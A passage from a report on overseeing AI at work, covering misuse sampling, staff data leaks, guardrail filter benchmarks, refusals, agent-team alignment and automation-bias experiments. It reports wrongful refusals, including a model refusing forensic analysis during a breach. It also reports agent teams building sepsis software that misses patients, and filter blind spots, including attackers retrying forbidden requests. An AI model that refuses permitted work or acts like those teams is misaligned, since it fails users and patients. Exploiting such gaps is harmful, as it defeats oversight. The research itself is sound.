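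A provider could estimate the rate of misuse by having people review a random sample of all accounts, including those that no software had flagged. If they found misuse in 12 of 10,000 accounts, the estimate would be 0.12%, with a plausible range of roughly 0.06% to 0.21%. The estimate would omit misuse that the reviewers failed to recognise. Sumers and colleagues point out that having people read unflagged conversations raises privacy concerns and is impractical on a large scale, though a small sample would be more practical.

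### What employees enter and what employers can see

Much of the academic evidence on what people type into chatbots still comes from asking them. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study by Zufferey and colleagues, who recruited 422 people, mainly in Europe. Among the 277 chatbot users whose answers *PrivacySIM* analyses, many shared details of their jobs or education, but few shared passwords, criminal records, religion or political views. People who ran a model on their own computers shared more. The participants were not all employees, and they were describing their own data, so the results are weak evidence of how often staff upload a client's files. The Melbourne survey is more useful here because it asked employees about uploading company information.

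The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported in *Caution* (2024) that it had received several notifications of breaches in which employees had given chatbots personal data, including patients' data. It later reported an increase, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches*, and its review of breaches in 2025, *AI vergroot risico's rond phishing en datalekken* (2026), has a chapter on the subject. In one case, staff of the city of Eindhoven put residents' and colleagues' data into public AI tools. *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026) attributes this to ignorance and convenience, not malice.

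Notifications have the same weakness as bans, because an organisation can report only the leaks it notices. A warning from the regulator may also prompt more reports even if leaks have not increased. Sellers of leak-prevention software can count what their customers' employees paste into chatbots, but they profit from alarming totals, and their customers are not a random sample of employers.

An employer has five main ways to find out what its own staff are doing. The table applies them to the forty-person design agency whose policy appeared earlier.

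| Method | What the agency would do | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | List each AI tool, its purpose and the person responsible | Tools that staff do not mention |
| Logs | Record who used the approved account, when and for what | Work done on personal accounts |
| Checks for confidential data | Scan uploads for passwords, card numbers and clients' names | A secret plan described in ordinary words |
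| Quality sampling | Compare 20 outputs a month with their sources | Errors that are rare but serious |
| Incident reports | Ask staff to report leaks and harmful mistakes | Mistakes that nobody notices or admits |

One Dutch municipality must record what part an AI application played in a process and why staff used it, under rules published in the country's official gazette (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 2025). It must also enter applications that use algorithms in a public national register.

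Small samples often miss rare errors. If 1% of the agency's outputs contain a serious error, a random sample of 20 will contain no serious errors about 82% of the time. The agency would have to check about 300 outputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. This is a serious problem for a large employer with hundreds of AI applications, because each needs its own sample.

### One capability, three hospital tasks

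*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes making sparse samples more useful by grouping a language model's jobs by ability, such as summarising, translating or extracting information, and monitoring each group together. Hospitals traditionally monitor each AI application separately. That made sense when each application had its own model, such as one that predicted sepsis, whose accuracy was bound to decline as patients became less like those in its training data. A language model, however, uses the same underlying abilities for many jobs.

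In their example, a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' stays, draft notes from recorded consultations and write discharge instructions. All three tasks involve summarising, and the model occasionally leaves something out of each. No single task has enough omissions to reveal a pattern. When staff examine the omissions from all three together, they find that the model leaves things out when the input exceeds a certain length, so they add a step that shortens the input for every task.

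An invented example shows why combining the tasks helps. Suppose staff check 200 outputs from each of three tasks, and 20 of each 200 come from long records. For each task they find two omissions, one of them in a long record. That is weak evidence that length matters, because even if it made no difference, at least one of the two omissions would come from a long record about 19% of the time. Across all three tasks, however, three of the six omissions come from long records, and chance alone would produce three or more less than 2% of the time.

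Staff could not read enough outputs to do this for every ability, so Kellogg and colleagues suggest two levels of checking. Automated measures and a second language model would screen outputs frequently and cheaply, and people would review flagged cases. Experts would also score samples for factual errors, and software could track how heavily doctors edited the drafts. The second model can be wrong too, so people would need to check its judgements periodically. Very risky applications, such as recommending treatment without a doctor's involvement, would still need their own monitoring.

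Finding a fault is only useful if someone can correct it, so Kellogg and colleagues want hospitals to name the people responsible for tracing the cause and restoring performance. A better prompt may be enough, or users may need training. Sometimes the hospital must switch the model off, which is difficult if staff have forgotten how to work without it. Kellogg's team therefore recommends regular practice at important tasks without AI.

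This is a proposal based on a hypothetical hospital, not a trial, so it does not show that combined monitoring catches more errors or helps more patients. Combining tasks could also hide a fault that affects only one of them. If only the discharge instructions sometimes gave the wrong dose, good results from the other two tasks would make the problem harder to see in the combined figures, so a hospital would also need to keep separate figures for each task.

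### Privacy, confidentiality and unread alarms

Records that help an employer find mistakes can also help it judge its staff. *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (2026) tested whether language models could estimate individuals' knowledge from 27,188 workplace messages by 43 people. The study treated the messages as highly sensitive and used them only for research. An employer could try the same thing with chatbot logs, which may be even more revealing because people ask about what they do not know. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that users considered their ChatGPT conversations about as sensitive as their browsing history.

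Employees already object to similar surveillance. The Dutch authority received more complaints about workplace cameras in 2025, some from employees whose employers had confronted them with footage, according to Linklaters' *Dutch Data Protection Authority complaints report 2025*. Employers can reduce the intrusion by deleting logs quickly, restricting who may read them and ruling out their use in performance reviews. If employees do not trust those limits, they may switch to personal accounts, which the employer cannot see. Kellogg and colleagues expect some hospital staff to develop their own uses without reporting them, and suggest offering recognition and technical help to those who come forward.

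Business customers have a similar objection to providers' monitoring, because their records may contain other people's secrets. Some had arranged for "zero data retention", under which the provider analyses each exchange and then discards it. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when someone tries hundreds of versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default, but a small group may do so in controlled circumstances, such as after an automatic flag, and a log records every access.

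Anthropic expected its data-log requirement to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In August, OpenAI announced that it was testing an alternative that looks for patterns across a business customer's conversations and sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal without the conversations.

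Anthropic then developed its own alternative with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the system, which lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches recent records for serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any warning to the customer.

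Anthropic found that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty using models that required retention. One said the new arrangement would let it use AI in parts of its business where it previously could not. Anthropic chose that quotation for a product announcement, but the episode is still useful evidence that a safeguard can keep customers from benefiting from a model, and a redesign may bring some of them back. One weakness of the new system is that a customer deliberately misusing the model would itself receive the warning.

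It also gives customers more work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must now provide staff to review the alerts. If a bank received 200 alerts a day and each took six minutes to assess, reviewing them would take 20 hours a day, or two to three full-time employees. If misuse is rare, most alerts may be false alarms, and reviewers may be tempted to skim them. If a breach follows an alert that nobody read, the log will show that the bank had a warning.

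## Tests of automatic filters and written rules for models

A bank's alert log records the messages a filter flagged but not the breaches it missed. Researchers can count both by testing the filter on messages they have already sorted into breaches and permitted messages. These tests measure errors much more exactly than live monitoring, but the test messages may not resemble what a company's staff and customers type.

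### How a business filter works

*SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter designed to stop employees from leaking confidential data or producing text that breaks company rules. Like the online shop's filters, it checks both requests and answers. It works in five steps.

1. It checks the request. Simple pattern matching finds items with a fixed format, such as card numbers and access keys. A language model then looks for customers' names and internal projects, and a third check compares the request with a map of the company's own documents.
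2. It acts on what it finds. It blocks high-risk requests, asks the user to confirm medium-risk ones, and masks low-risk details with a placeholder.
3. It sends the cleaned request to the main model, which writes an answer.
4. It checks the answer for bias, abuse and breaches of policy. Where trusted sources are available, it also checks facts.
5. It passes a clean answer and rewrites or regenerates a faulty one. If that fails, it sends the answer to a person.

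Other filters refuse a request at the last step instead of rewriting it. In one of Desai and colleagues' examples, a software engineer asks for help with a login error and accidentally pastes in a working access key. The filter blocks the request and explains why, the engineer replaces the key with a placeholder, and the model then suggests likely causes of the error. Checking only the answer would have been too late, because the key would already have left the company.

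### Scoring a filter

Researchers mainly use four measures to score filters. The last column of the table shows their values for the hardest of SafeGPT's three tests, which covered healthcare, finance and companies' proprietary information. The published percentages imply that this test contained 22 breaches and 28 permitted requests.

| Measure | Meaning | SafeGPT on business requests |
|---|---|---|
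| Recall | Share of breaches that the filter flags | 15 of 22, or 68% |
| False-positive rate | Share of permitted messages that the filter flags | 22 of 28, or 79% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are real breaches | 15 of 37, or 41% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 51% |

SafeGPT had a lower F1 in this test than a plain list of banned words. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The word list caught all 22 breaches and wrongly flagged only 14 permitted requests. Desai and colleagues describe SafeGPT's over-blocking as a deliberate choice to protect intellectual property, but the word list protected it better while blocking less.

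SafeGPT did better on the other two tests. It caught 42 of 60 requests containing personal data, two more than pattern matching alone, and flagged no permitted requests. It also caught all 45 policy violations in a test set where the simpler filters caught none. This is good evidence that checking the meaning of a text can find violations that format checks cannot.

Desai and colleagues report 92% precision, 87% recall and a false-positive rate below 12%, but their detailed results do not support these figures. Pooling their three tests gives about 82% precision, 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 22%. The tests used only about 225 messages, all of them synthetic.

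A filter with a 79% false-positive rate would not be worth using if it refused every request it flagged. In the earlier refund example, the agent stopped being worthwhile once mistaken blocking removed 30% of the value. SafeGPT can instead mask a detail or ask for confirmation, which disrupts the user less, but Desai and colleagues did not study how employees would adapt to it over time.

### From a written policy to a software check

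Most companies write their rules in prose, which software cannot enforce directly. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) used language models to turn such rules into working checks for two real business systems, a human resources system and one for a security operations centre, where staff watch for attacks.

A model reads the system's design documents and picks out the sentences that set limits. It sorts these into rules about permitted requests, forbidden requests, permitted answers and forbidden answers, and a second model checks the sorting. The software adds examples from the documents and turns the rules and examples into instructions for a small, fast language model. A security engineer can approve the instructions, reject them or ask for changes before they go live. The small model then reads each live message and returns a verdict with a short reason, and the software allows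 the message, blocks it or raises an alert.

The human-resources system, for example, allows a request to update an address but blocks a message containing the street address itself, because the address is personal data.

Kholkar and Ahuja tested the two halves of the process separately. To test how well models extract rules, they compared the models' lists of rules with lists written by security engineers. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53% of the human-resources rules and 19% of the security rules. None of the other three models in the published results found more than 18% of the rules in either system.

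The enforcement test used 100 requests and 100 answers for each system. GPT-4o correctly judged 73% of requests and 71% of answers for the human-resources system, and 70% and 68% for the security system. The smallest model, Gemma 1B, was right 32% to 42% of the time, worse than a coin toss.

Kholkar and Ahuja consider GPT-4o accurate enough to be useful as a first check, with people handling unclear cases. But accuracy combines misses and false positives, which have very different consequences. If a human-resources desk received 500 requests a day like those in the test, the filter would misjudge about 135 of them.

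The engineers put both policies into use after minimal changes, but the missing rules are a more serious problem than the badly worded ones, because a reviewer can correct bad wording much more easily than notice that a rule is absent. Newer models would probably find more of the rules. A company could also have its engineers list the rules and use the model only to turn them into checks.

### The same filter in different businesses

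A company that buys a ready-made filter needs to know whether the filter works in its own field. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 filters across eight areas in *POLY-GUARD*. They extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policies written by regulators, professional bodies and companies. Language models then wrote examples that broke each rule and rewrote them as permitted messages on the same topic, so a filter has to recognise more than the topic to do well.

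The table shows four of the filters, with recall first and F1 second, both in per cent. The human-resources column uses policies from service companies such as Microsoft and Adobe.

| Filter | Human resources | Finance | Law | Education | Writing code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Granite Guardian (3B) | 89 / 80 | 86 / 90 | 74 / 80 | 84 / 80 | 55 / 64 | 90 / 85 |
| Meta Llama Guard 4 | 24 / 36 | 61 / 59 | 66 / 57 | 23 / 34 | 29 / 39 | 76 / 84 |
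| Amazon Bedrock Guardrail | 43 / 56 | 53 / 64 | 33 / 46 | 44 / 57 | 37 / 44 | 80 / 80 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Safety | 3 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 3 |

Microsoft's near-zero scores probably reflect a difference in purpose, since its filter was built to catch hatred and violence rather than insider trading. A bank that installed such a filter could still wrongly assume it was protected against financial misconduct.

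About half of the messages in the test were breaches, which makes F1 easy to misread. A filter that flagged every message would have 100% recall and about 50% precision, for an F1 of about 67%. Meta's and Amazon's filters scored below that in five of the six areas shown.

Kang and colleagues also report that smaller filters sometimes beat larger ones. Their example is Llama Guard 3, whose small version had an average F1 of 48.5%, against 42.3% for the large one. But the small version's recall and precision were both close to 50% in almost every area, as random flagging would produce. The comparison therefore shows that the large version missed a great deal, and gives little reason to choose the small one.

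The filters generally missed breaches more often than they raised false alarms. On social media rules, their average precision was 70% and their average recall 48%. IBM's filter was an exception in human resources. Judging by its scores, it wrongly flagged roughly a third of the permitted messages there, compared with about 4% in finance, so a company could reasonably use it in finance but not in human resources.

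A new version of a filter can also perform worse than the previous one on some types of content. Llama Guard's average F1 on Instagram's rules rose from 29% in the first version to 61% in the fourth, but its score for hate speech fell from 78% to 73% between the third and fourth. Deployers should therefore repeat their own tests before they accept an update.

### Policies that change

Many ready-made filters learn a fixed set of rules during training. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) points out that these rules may differ from the deployer's own policy. For instance, the design agency from the earlier example might sign a client who forbids any mention of an unreleased product. Retraining a filter for one client would make little sense, so the agency would want to add a sentence to a list of written rules instead.

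AdaGuard, built at the American bank Capital One, receives each request with a list of policies and returns a verdict on each policy. It can explain its reasoning for every policy, for none, or only for those it rates as difficult enough to need it. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ADAGUARD*, trained it to make this selection by comparing its verdicts with and without reasoning. The reward was highest when reasoning corrected a mistake and lowest when reasoning made a correct verdict wrong.

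The test policies came from 20 categories kept out of training. The F1 in this table averages the scores for breaches and permitted requests, so it is not directly comparable with Kang and colleagues' figures.

| Filter | F1 on unseen policies | Average time per request, all tests |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6% | 2.6 seconds |
| AdaGuard, reasoning when needed | 88.2% | 7.5 seconds |
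| AdaGuard, always reasoning | 88.2% | 11.6 seconds |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 73.7% | 0.8 seconds |
| Gemma 4 (26B), a general model | 88.8% | 3.9 seconds |

Selective reasoning gave the same F1 as constant reasoning and took about two-thirds as long. A customer chatting with an online shop would still notice a seven-second wait, and the gain over no reasoning was only 1.6 points. The larger general model was faster and slightly more accurate, so AdaGuard's main advantage is that it needs less memory.

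Longer reasoning does not always help. OpenAI's open safeguard model scored 86.7% on the same unseen policies at its lowest reasoning setting and 77.7% at its highest, which took about a minute per request. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues scored AdaGuard's verdicts policy by policy, its F1 was 90% on easy policies and 63.5% on hard ones.

The "unseen" policies came from the same synthetic process as the training policies. Kazemi Rad and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing on policies from real deployments, which are likely to be vaguer and may contradict each other.

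### From a test set to a million messages

Breaches make up a much smaller share of messages in a live business than in a balanced test set. Suppose a company handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are breaches, and its filter has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, which is better than most of the results above.

| | Breaches | Permitted messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
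| Passed | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flags are correct. Reading all the flags at two minutes each would take one person 363 hours, or about nine weeks of full-time work, even if that person made no mistakes.

The same filter would have 99% precision and an F1 of 94% on a test set with equal numbers of breaches and permitted messages, but its F1 on this traffic is 15%. Accuracy is even less informative, because the filter is right about 99.0% of messages, while one that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns against relying on accuracy alone for this reason.

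Catching the last 100 breaches would barely change the reviewer's workload. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce it to 63 hours, and nearly half of the flags would be real breaches. Amer and colleagues proved that perfect filtering is impossible for some policies, but a filter doesn't have to be perfect to reduce the workload this much.

Automatically blocking every flagged message would save the company the reviewing time but block 11 permitted messages for each breach stopped. That could be worthwhile if the breaches were leaked customer records, but it would not be if they were off-topic questions about the Empire State Building.

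To do this calculation, a company needs to know how common violations are in its own traffic, which it can estimate by sampling. When violations are very rare, daily estimates are highly uncertain, so *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) suggests combining a week's results.

Tests of automatic filters often use unusually hard messages. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) tested a business filter on 29 drafts, many written to defeat it. The filter's precision was 73% and its recall 69%, which is consistent with the filter catching 11 of 16 violations and wrongly blocking 4 of 13 clean drafts. According to the study, these results show how the filter fails but do not measure how often it would fail on ordinary work.

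The labels used to test a filter may also be wrong. For *Protect* (2025), Avinash, Pareek and Hada used a language model to recheck labels in the public and private data they had gathered, and audited samples of its changes. They changed about 21% of the labels. Among the text messages, 9,738 labels changed from violation to permitted, and only 341 from permitted to violation. A filter scored against the original labels could have been marked wrong for correct decisions, though the new labels may contain errors too.

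Prepared data also stays the same while staff find new uses for a model, customers ask about new products, and fraudsters adapt. A test can show which filter works better on a given set of messages and expose a gap such as Microsoft's in finance, but it cannot measure how much money the filter would save or predict what people would do after it blocked them.

### When the answer is no

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used usage records to study whether people kept chatting after a model refused their first request. A simple comparison would mislead, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early anyway. Kireyev therefore compared nearly identical requests that a model refused on one occasion and answered on another, partly by chance, which comes close to an experiment.

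The data came from two public collections of conversations with 15 models. Kireyev could make precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a group of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of people who wrote back by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. For the Koala model, the simple comparison showed a 21-point drop, but the careful one showed a drop of only 3 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

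The loss also depends on who is asking. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points per refusal in ordinary traffic and 2.9 points per refusal in a sample with more risky requests. In another group, many users tried again after a refusal.

These figures include correct refusals. A shop loses nothing of value if its agent refuses a fraudster who then leaves. The models were also old, and many of the users were enthusiasts and testers. Kireyev's results show that refusals can make people leave a conversation, but they do not measure how much business a company loses through wrongful refusals.

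Wrongful refusals often occur because a harmless request resembles a harmful one. A clerk who wants a summary of a stabbing victim's statement, for example, has to mention the stabbing. Explaining the purpose of the request may not help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models that an organisation can run on its own computers refused legitimate requests more often when told that the work concerned criminal law.

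A refusal can do harm in an emergency. In July 2026, someone broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company's main cloud-based language model refused to analyse the forensic data. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that this delayed the response. Its summary does not give the length of the delay, and Talos is the security research arm of Cisco, which sells security products. Still, this is the kind of harm that Amer and colleagues warned about, in which a blocked answer leaves a defender exposed.

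Providers sometimes knowingly accept wrongful refusals. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its filter caught almost all questions about biology and sent them to a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company feared the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the launch for everyone by weeks or months, so Anthropic accepted weaker answers to harmless questions, such as a student's question about cells.

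Anthropic then rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the filter. In August 2026, it reported that the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model in its tests. That figure covers all biology requests, so it is not the false-positive rate, and Anthropic does not report how many harmful requests the new version missed. The filter still sent professional drug research to the weaker model. The case supports both halves of the economic argument, because a crude safeguard allowed most customers to benefit early while depriving biologists of much of the benefit.

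### Written rules for teams of agents

Written rules can also guide models directly, without a filter, but this becomes harder when several agents share a task. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that a team of agents could behave worse than one agent running on the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and tested remedies in *Aligning AI Teams*.

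In their two software tasks, they compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They instructed the agents to achieve at least 95% recall and an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500.

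The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between missing patients and overspending. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and reaching 95% recall meant treating at least 27 of those 28, at an average cost of at least $1,445. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's software had a recall 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two.

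The other task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, although false articles attracted more readers. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot infer a team's behavior from the model's capability or from the team's record on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran most versions of each task about 30 times and tried several changes to the team.

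| Change | What it involved | Effect on the software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | All nine agents could discuss the work | Partial help for some models on sepsis, unreliable overall |
| Mutual critique | Agents reviewed each other's parts, in some versions with safety in mind | Unreliable |
| Safety specification | The manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work | Some help, inconsistent |
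| Safety lead | One programmer was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any part | Often effective, but uneven across models |
| Specification and lead together | Both of the above | Most reliable, though one model still fell 8 points short on news |

The likely explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, 84% of the single agent's advantage disappeared. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because they did not assign the behaviours at random and the explanation fitted the news task less well.

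The safety specification hardly changed how often agents tested the software, but it seems to have made each programmer more cautious. That may be why it combined well with a safety lead, who looked for problems and had the authority to fix them. The design agency's policy names an owner for a similar reason, although a human director and a software agent may neglect their duties for quite different reasons.

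Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, some with respectable projects and others with plans such as evading sanctions. Another Claude model scored the proposals against the ethical principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. With Opus 4.1, teams scored worse than a single agent, but a team with an independent ethics lead scored better than the single agent, and adding a safety specification improved its score further. For most of the other models, the gap between teams and a single agent was smaller.

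All the teams used Anthropic's models. The software tasks forced a conflict between safety and business goals that ordinary projects may not have. A higher safety score also cost more, because catching more sepsis meant paying for more treatment. The benchmark throughout was a single agent, and a hospital would not necessarily choose that agent's balance between patients and money.

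## Experiments on training users and on human review

Automatic filters leave many of the hardest cases to people, and providers' policies require human review of important decisions. This assumes that people notice a model's mistakes, or would if companies closed the training gaps many of them report. Researchers can test the assumption by planting mistakes and measuring the resulting damage. Such experiments separate cause from coincidence much better than surveys do, but participants know they are being studied and usually see far more errors than they would at work.

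### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test, which ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional reference materials and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Three physicians then scored everyone's reasoning without knowing who had received the errors.

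| Measure | Sound advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The group was small, but the effect is too large to attribute to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in reasoning scores is 8.3 to 19.7 points.

The averages also understate the effect of wrong advice, because they include three cases where both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors reduced correct first-choice diagnoses in the other three by roughly 29 to 37 points. NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors, reports that only about 70% of the participating doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably even larger.

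Twenty hours is far more training than most companies give their staff, but it did not make these doctors reliable reviewers. It may still have helped them, but every participant had taken the course, so there were no untrained doctors to compare them with. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors, has the same limitation.

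*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) recruited 313 American adults online in December 2025 and had some of them do an exercise playing the part of a language model during its training. Those 141 people averaged 55.2 on a scale of AI literacy, against 51.4 for the 133 in the control group, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. But participants rated their own literacy, and people who feel better informed will not necessarily catch more mistakes and may check less.

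Training users can also improve the model's answers. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people to solve survival puzzles by ranking options in an emergency. Each person made a ranking alone and then revised it with an AI assistant, both before and after a lesson on prompting. For some, the lesson focused on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. After the lesson, the assistant copied people's wrong rankings less often and gave better advice, although errors still spread through the conversations. The study had no group without a lesson, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

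### The consultants who did worse with GPT-4

A 2023 experiment gives more reason to doubt short courses. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic tasks to do with or without GPT-4. On creative and writing tasks, such as developing and marketing a new shoe, the consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better results.

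In another task, consultants had to choose which of a company's brands deserved investment. The spreadsheets suggested one answer, but details in the interview notes pointed to another. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would give a convincing wrong answer. Without AI, 84% of the consultants chose correctly. One Useful Thing's *centaurs and cyborgs*, by the study's co-author Ethan Mollick, puts the figure at 70% for consultants who were only given GPT-4 and 60% for those who also received a short briefing on how to use it.

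Chance may account for some of that ten-point gap, so this is weak evidence that the briefing did harm, though better evidence that it did not help. Perhaps showing people how to get good results from a tool also leads them to expect good results from it.

Mollick also recalls that the team had trouble finding a task on which unaided consultants would consistently beat the model, so the model's failure was unusual even in 2023. GPT-4 is now far out of date, which makes the experiment a poor guide to the tasks current models get wrong. Its evidence on how people respond to a convincing wrong answer is less dated, because the doctors in Pakistan responded in much the same way two years later, though they used a newer model and had received much longer training.

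### When the person makes the result worse

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases, and gave half of the doctors access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

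Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern in a much larger body of research. Their 2024 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This is a demanding standard, because if a model is right 90% of the time, a person 70% and the two together 85%, the pair counts as a failure even though the person has gained 15 percentage points.

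Combining people with AI tended to reduce performance on decisions and improve it on creating content. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse than the AI's own. Reviewing a model's answer mostly means deciding whether to accept it, so it resembles the tasks on which combinations did worse.

Most of the systems in those experiments predated ChatGPT-class models, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer evidence is less favourable to human review. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a meta-analysis of work with generative AI that adds new studies automatically. In October 2026 it found that people working with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.52.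 Stronger models have not solved the problem and may be making it worse, because a person reviewing a better model has more correct answers to change wrongly.

Some trials with doctors are more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' decisions about patient care. Other work it cites suggests larger gains when doctors have AI training or a workflow designed for collaboration. Its own experiment, with an assistant that made suggestions during a simulated consultation, again found signs of over-reliance.

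These results undermine the common assumption that adding human review necessarily makes a system safer, but they don't prove that companies should drop it. An average score gives all mistakes equal weight, while in a hospital one fatal dose matters far more than ten clumsy sentences. A reviewer who stops the fatal dose is worth having even if they slightly lower the average.

### Why people miss mistakes

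The usual explanation for why people accept a model's wrong answers is that the answers are fluently written. Readers tend to check a wrong figure in a garbled paragraph but may miss it in a polished one. In the consulting experiment, graders rated the quality of AI users' recommendations higher even when the answer was wrong, and Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute concludes that polished output is not the same as sound reasoning. The explanation is plausible but unproven. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested whether fluency makes people more likely to defer to a machine.

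There is better evidence that people defer to a system that has earned their trust. The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
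|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Fluent prose cannot explain this result, because the product did not exist and the suggestions were numbers on a scale. A language model that makes one serious mistake in fifty answers will often give its user far more than ten correct answers in a row. Users may therefore become worse at reviewing answers as models improve. One Useful Thing reports that Dell'Acqua found something similar in a separate experiment, in which recruiters became careless when their AI was of high quality.

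Reviewers also need something to check the answer against. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. The account manager at the design agency could find the late-delivery penalty because she had the contract in front of her. If she had asked the chatbot how courts treat such penalties, she would have had nothing to check its answer against, and she probably would not have known enough law to doubt it.

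Knowledge of the subject can partly replace a source. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the beginners. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, the AI also influenced the more advanced trainees much less, though the group was too small to give more than a rough idea of the difference. This supports Anthropic's rule that reviewers of high-risk output must be qualified in the field, and a course on AI is not a substitute for that qualification.

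Time pressure is harder to assess, because none of these experiments varied the time available. *Behavioral indicators of overreliance*, a study summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), still shows what hurried use looks like. Its 77 participants solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a model that researchers primed with plausible misinformation. People who relied on it too much tended to skip reading the task, copy whole paragraphs and accept false statements even after hesitating. Careful users read the task first and worked in small steps. A manager could look for the same signs in how staff handle drafts, before a mistake surfaces.

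### Warnings, sources and second opinions

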